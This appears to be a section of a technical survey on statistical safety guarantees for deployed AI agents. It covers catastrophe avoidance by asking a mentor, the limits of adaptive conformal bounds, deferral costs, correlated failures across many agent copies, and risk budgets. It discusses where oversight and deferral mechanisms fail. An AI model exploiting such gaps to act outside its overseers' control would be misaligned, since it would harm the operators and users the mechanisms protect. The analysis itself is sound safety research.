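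### Errors that can't be undone

A long-run error rate is an average, so later successes can offset earlier errors. Offsetting makes little sense if an error ends the deployment or does permanent damage. If each action has an independent 1% chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance of getting through 100 actions without any is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem. At each step, an agent either acts or asks a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of each action's chance of avoiding it at that step, given that none has happened yet. The aim is to bring this product close to the mentor's as the number of steps T grows, while the agent asks for help less and less often.

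An average risk that goes to zero isn't enough to support a safety claim. If the risk per step is 1/√T over T steps, it goes to zero as T grows. But for T = 10,000 the risk is 1% per step, so a catastrophe is practically certain over the 10,000 steps.

The agent never observes these probabilities, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe occurred. It learns only from what the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

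They show that even with this assumption, an agent that asks at a vanishing rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. They also show that an algorithm can bring both the extra risk and the rate of asking down to zero if the mentor's behavior belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn in the usual setting, where errors are harmless.

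*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The paper compares its total reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows their own path. Many earlier guarantees instead measure each decision from the state the agent has already reached. By that standard, an agent that has deleted the database makes no further errors if nothing it does matters anymore. ACI's average has a similar weakness, because it counts errors on the cases that arrive, including those that follow a disaster.

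These results show what is possible in principle, but their assumptions are strong. The mentor has to answer before the agent acts, and the agent can become only about as safe as the mentor. The bound on lost reward in the second paper grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For n = 10 and a million steps, the bound is about 530,000 if we ignore constants, which is more than half the number of steps.

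The operator can often make errors recoverable instead. If the company backs up its database every hour, a deletion loses at most an hour of data. An agent can also work on a copy of the records until someone approves the changes, or send emails after a delay. But a backup can't undo a leaked password or an injury.

### When deferring does harm

ACI's bound relies on a safe option always being available. Wu and colleagues assume that a recovery action such as emergency braking or hovering always exists. This is reasonable for a drone with enough battery, but less so for a car on a crowded motorway. An office agent that stops halfway through moving data between two systems may leave both incomplete. The operator can reduce this risk by letting the agent defer only before it starts a task or at a few safe stopping points, but an error between those points then goes uncorrected for longer.

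Deferring can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In Huriot and colleagues' harder environment, the controller reached 5.9 goals per run unfiltered, 1.2 with a fixed threshold, and 0.8 with ACI at a 10% target. The backup controller was driving for 46% of the steps. In *CoSMO*'s simulations, the agent reached every target in 18.4% of trips when it acted on the most likely label and in 13.8% when it used the calibrated sets. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this drop to narrow corridors, which the extra safety distances often block.

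Such losses may be acceptable for a robot searching for a chair. But if the agent handles emergency calls, an unanswered case is itself a harm and should be counted in the loss, and ACI's bound then no longer applies.

### Deployments too short for the average

ACI allows up to 21 excess errors, which hardly matter over 100,000 decisions. But at a 10% target, the bound permits up to 26 errors in the first 50 decisions, which is more than half.

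*SPLICE* (2026), a method for filling gaps in time series, reports the same problem with real durations. For 91 days of hourly predictions, its two-sided bound allows the error rate to differ from the target by up to 4.6 percentage points. The bound drops below one point only after 9,980 predictions, which take more than a year. *SPLICE* reports that measured coverage was much closer to the target, and explains that the worst case requires an adversarial sequence of errors. But the bound itself is doubtful, because the method keeps the working level from falling below a fixed floor, while the proof adds up the updates as if there were no floor.

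Huriot and colleagues suggest carrying the working level over from one task to the next, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones. This makes the average error rate meaningful for an operator who runs thousands of similar tasks. It is less useful to a customer whose task went wrong, because they benefit from the average only if they return with more tasks.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) gives a bound for a single new run of a robot that plans with a learned model of its surroundings. The method caps ACI's error margin at a value calibrated on complete earlier runs. With a probability of at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps in which the model's error exceeds the margin is at most

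α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT),

where α_cal and α_traj are tolerances for the calibration on whole runs and λ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the last term is 19 percentage points for a run of 100 steps and 1.9 for 1,000. The new run also has to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, so the bound no longer holds for arbitrary changes in the data.

### Many copies of one agent

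Operators often run many copies of the same agent, and the long-run error rate doesn't show whether they fail separately or together. Suppose 1,200 copies each make one decision a minute, and 1% of all decisions are wrong. If the errors are independent, there are about 12 a minute, and more than 30 would be very rare. If the copies always fail together, the same rate means 1,200 errors in one minute out of every hundred.

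Copies share their weights and usually their prompt, so a case that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

Late feedback makes shared errors worse. If outcomes arrive an hour late, the 1,200 copies make 72,000 decisions before the first correction. Suppose the copies share one working level, and a change in the data makes all of these decisions wrong. By the time the outcomes of that first hour are in, the level has fallen to about −324, and the copies defer on everything for roughly nine hours. Ten hours after the failure began, the average error rate equals the 10% target.

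Even slow drift is a problem at this scale. Under Wang and colleagues' bound for delayed feedback, the miss rate can exceed its target by as much as the delay times the largest change in the score distribution between consecutive decisions, plus an allowance for dependence between decisions. With a delay of 72,000 decisions, a largest change of one millionth per decision adds 7.2 percentage points to the allowed excess.

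A monitor can't help during the first hour either, because it depends on the same late outcomes. The operator could count every action as wrong until its outcome is known, but then all 1,200 copies together could take only 23 actions, about a second's work, before they had to wait or defer.

An easier precaution is to give new kinds of work to a small group of copies first. Twelve copies make 720 decisions in an hour, and if those turn out badly, the operator can keep the other 1,188 copies from starting. Correlated errors help here because a failure in the small group is a good sign that the rest would probably fail too. The precaution fails if the change reaches all copies at once, for instance through a shared database.

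### Stronger claims and what they cost

An operator can make a stronger claim by limiting the number of bad steps in a short window. On arbitrary data, allowing at most one error in ten requires nine deferrals after each error. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, get by with far fewer interventions because they also limit how bad a single step can be. Their safety margin h is the distance to a pedestrian beyond the required minimum. At each step, h shrinks by a factor μ slightly below 1 and then changes by an amount proportional to r, which depends on the car's action. In a good step, r is at least δ. In a bad step it is lower, but never below −ν. If at most M of W consecutive steps are bad and h is not negative at the start, it is not negative at the end either, provided that

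μ^M (1 − μ^(W−M)) δ ≥ (1 − μ^M) ν.

The proof considers the worst order, in which all the bad steps come last. The experiments allowed one bad step in five, with ν = 3.8δ. The bad step can then undo at most 3.8 times the minimum gain from a good step, which is slightly less than what remains of the gains from the four good steps.

The car normally uses a fast controller that may relax the safety constraint, and it switches to a conservative one when bad steps accumulate. In the hardest simulation, with three pedestrians whose positions were uncertain by up to 5 meters, the fast controller alone kept a safe distance in 67% of runs and the conservative one in 98%. Two versions of the switching rule did so in 94% and 96%. Across all scenarios, they used the conservative controller in only about 1 to 3% of steps, but 4 to 6% of runs in the hardest simulation still failed to keep a safe distance.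 The theorem assumes that bad steps stay within the limit, and switching controllers doesn't ensure this. Chang and colleagues also note that switching can't help once no available action can return the car to safety.

Another kind of claim bounds the risk over the next few steps, given the current situation. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, forecasts traffic conditions and lets a simulated car take only actions that keep enough distance under all plausible forecasts. The forecast range misses the true conditions with a probability of at most α, and the predicted distance at each step is too large with a probability of at most q. The car then keeps its distance for the next n steps with a probability of at least

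1 − α − nq.

This requires the learned predictors to be calibrated for every situation the car can reach, a much stronger condition than average coverage. In a merging test with frequent changes in traffic, collisions fell from 17.5% without a safety layer to 6.7% with a fixed constraint and 0.2% with the full method. A summary table for the same test gives the full method 1.9% averaged over all settings, but the detailed results average about 0.3%. Tomashevskiy leaves for future work the question of how often the safety layer had to intervene, so the loss of autonomy is unknown.

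Over a long deployment, these small risks add up. Tomashevskiy bounds the probability of any violation in T steps by the number of n-step blocks times (α + nq). With α = 1%, q = 0.1% and n = 10, the bound is 2% per block and 200% over 1,000 steps, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. To keep the total bound at 5% over those 1,000 steps, the bound per block has to be 0.05%.

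Promising a low error rate for each kind of input can also leave many cases unanswered. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) controls risk separately for each combination of missing inputs in a collection of video clips. The system answered 99% of cases when nothing was missing and about 35% when either the sound or the picture was missing. It answered none when the text was missing, because it couldn't certify a threshold for those cases.

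The simplest strong claim is a limit on total errors. If the agent stops acting after its tenth wrong action, it can't make more than ten, whatever the data, as long as the operator learns of each error before the next decision. An agent that is wrong in 1% of its actions would reach this limit after about 1,000 actions on average, then defer every decision until someone restarts it. If the operator resets the error count at each restart, total errors are no longer limited, and the claim is again only about the average error rate.

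No such budget works for irreparable errors, because even one is too many, so the operator has to limit their probability in advance. A target error rate of 0.0005% per action is enough to keep the total chance of such an error below 5% over 10,000 actions. At that rate, the conformal formula for a confidence cutoff needs at least 199,999 calibration cases, and with exactly 199,999 the cutoff has to be higher than the confidence of the most confident wrong answer among them. A single confident mistake could therefore make the agent defer on nearly everything. The guarantee also no longer holds once the data shift.

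The requirement is easier to meet if the operator can tell in advance which actions are irreversible. If only 100 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, each can have an error probability of 0.05%, and 1,999 calibration cases of irreversible actions are enough. A person could also approve all 100.
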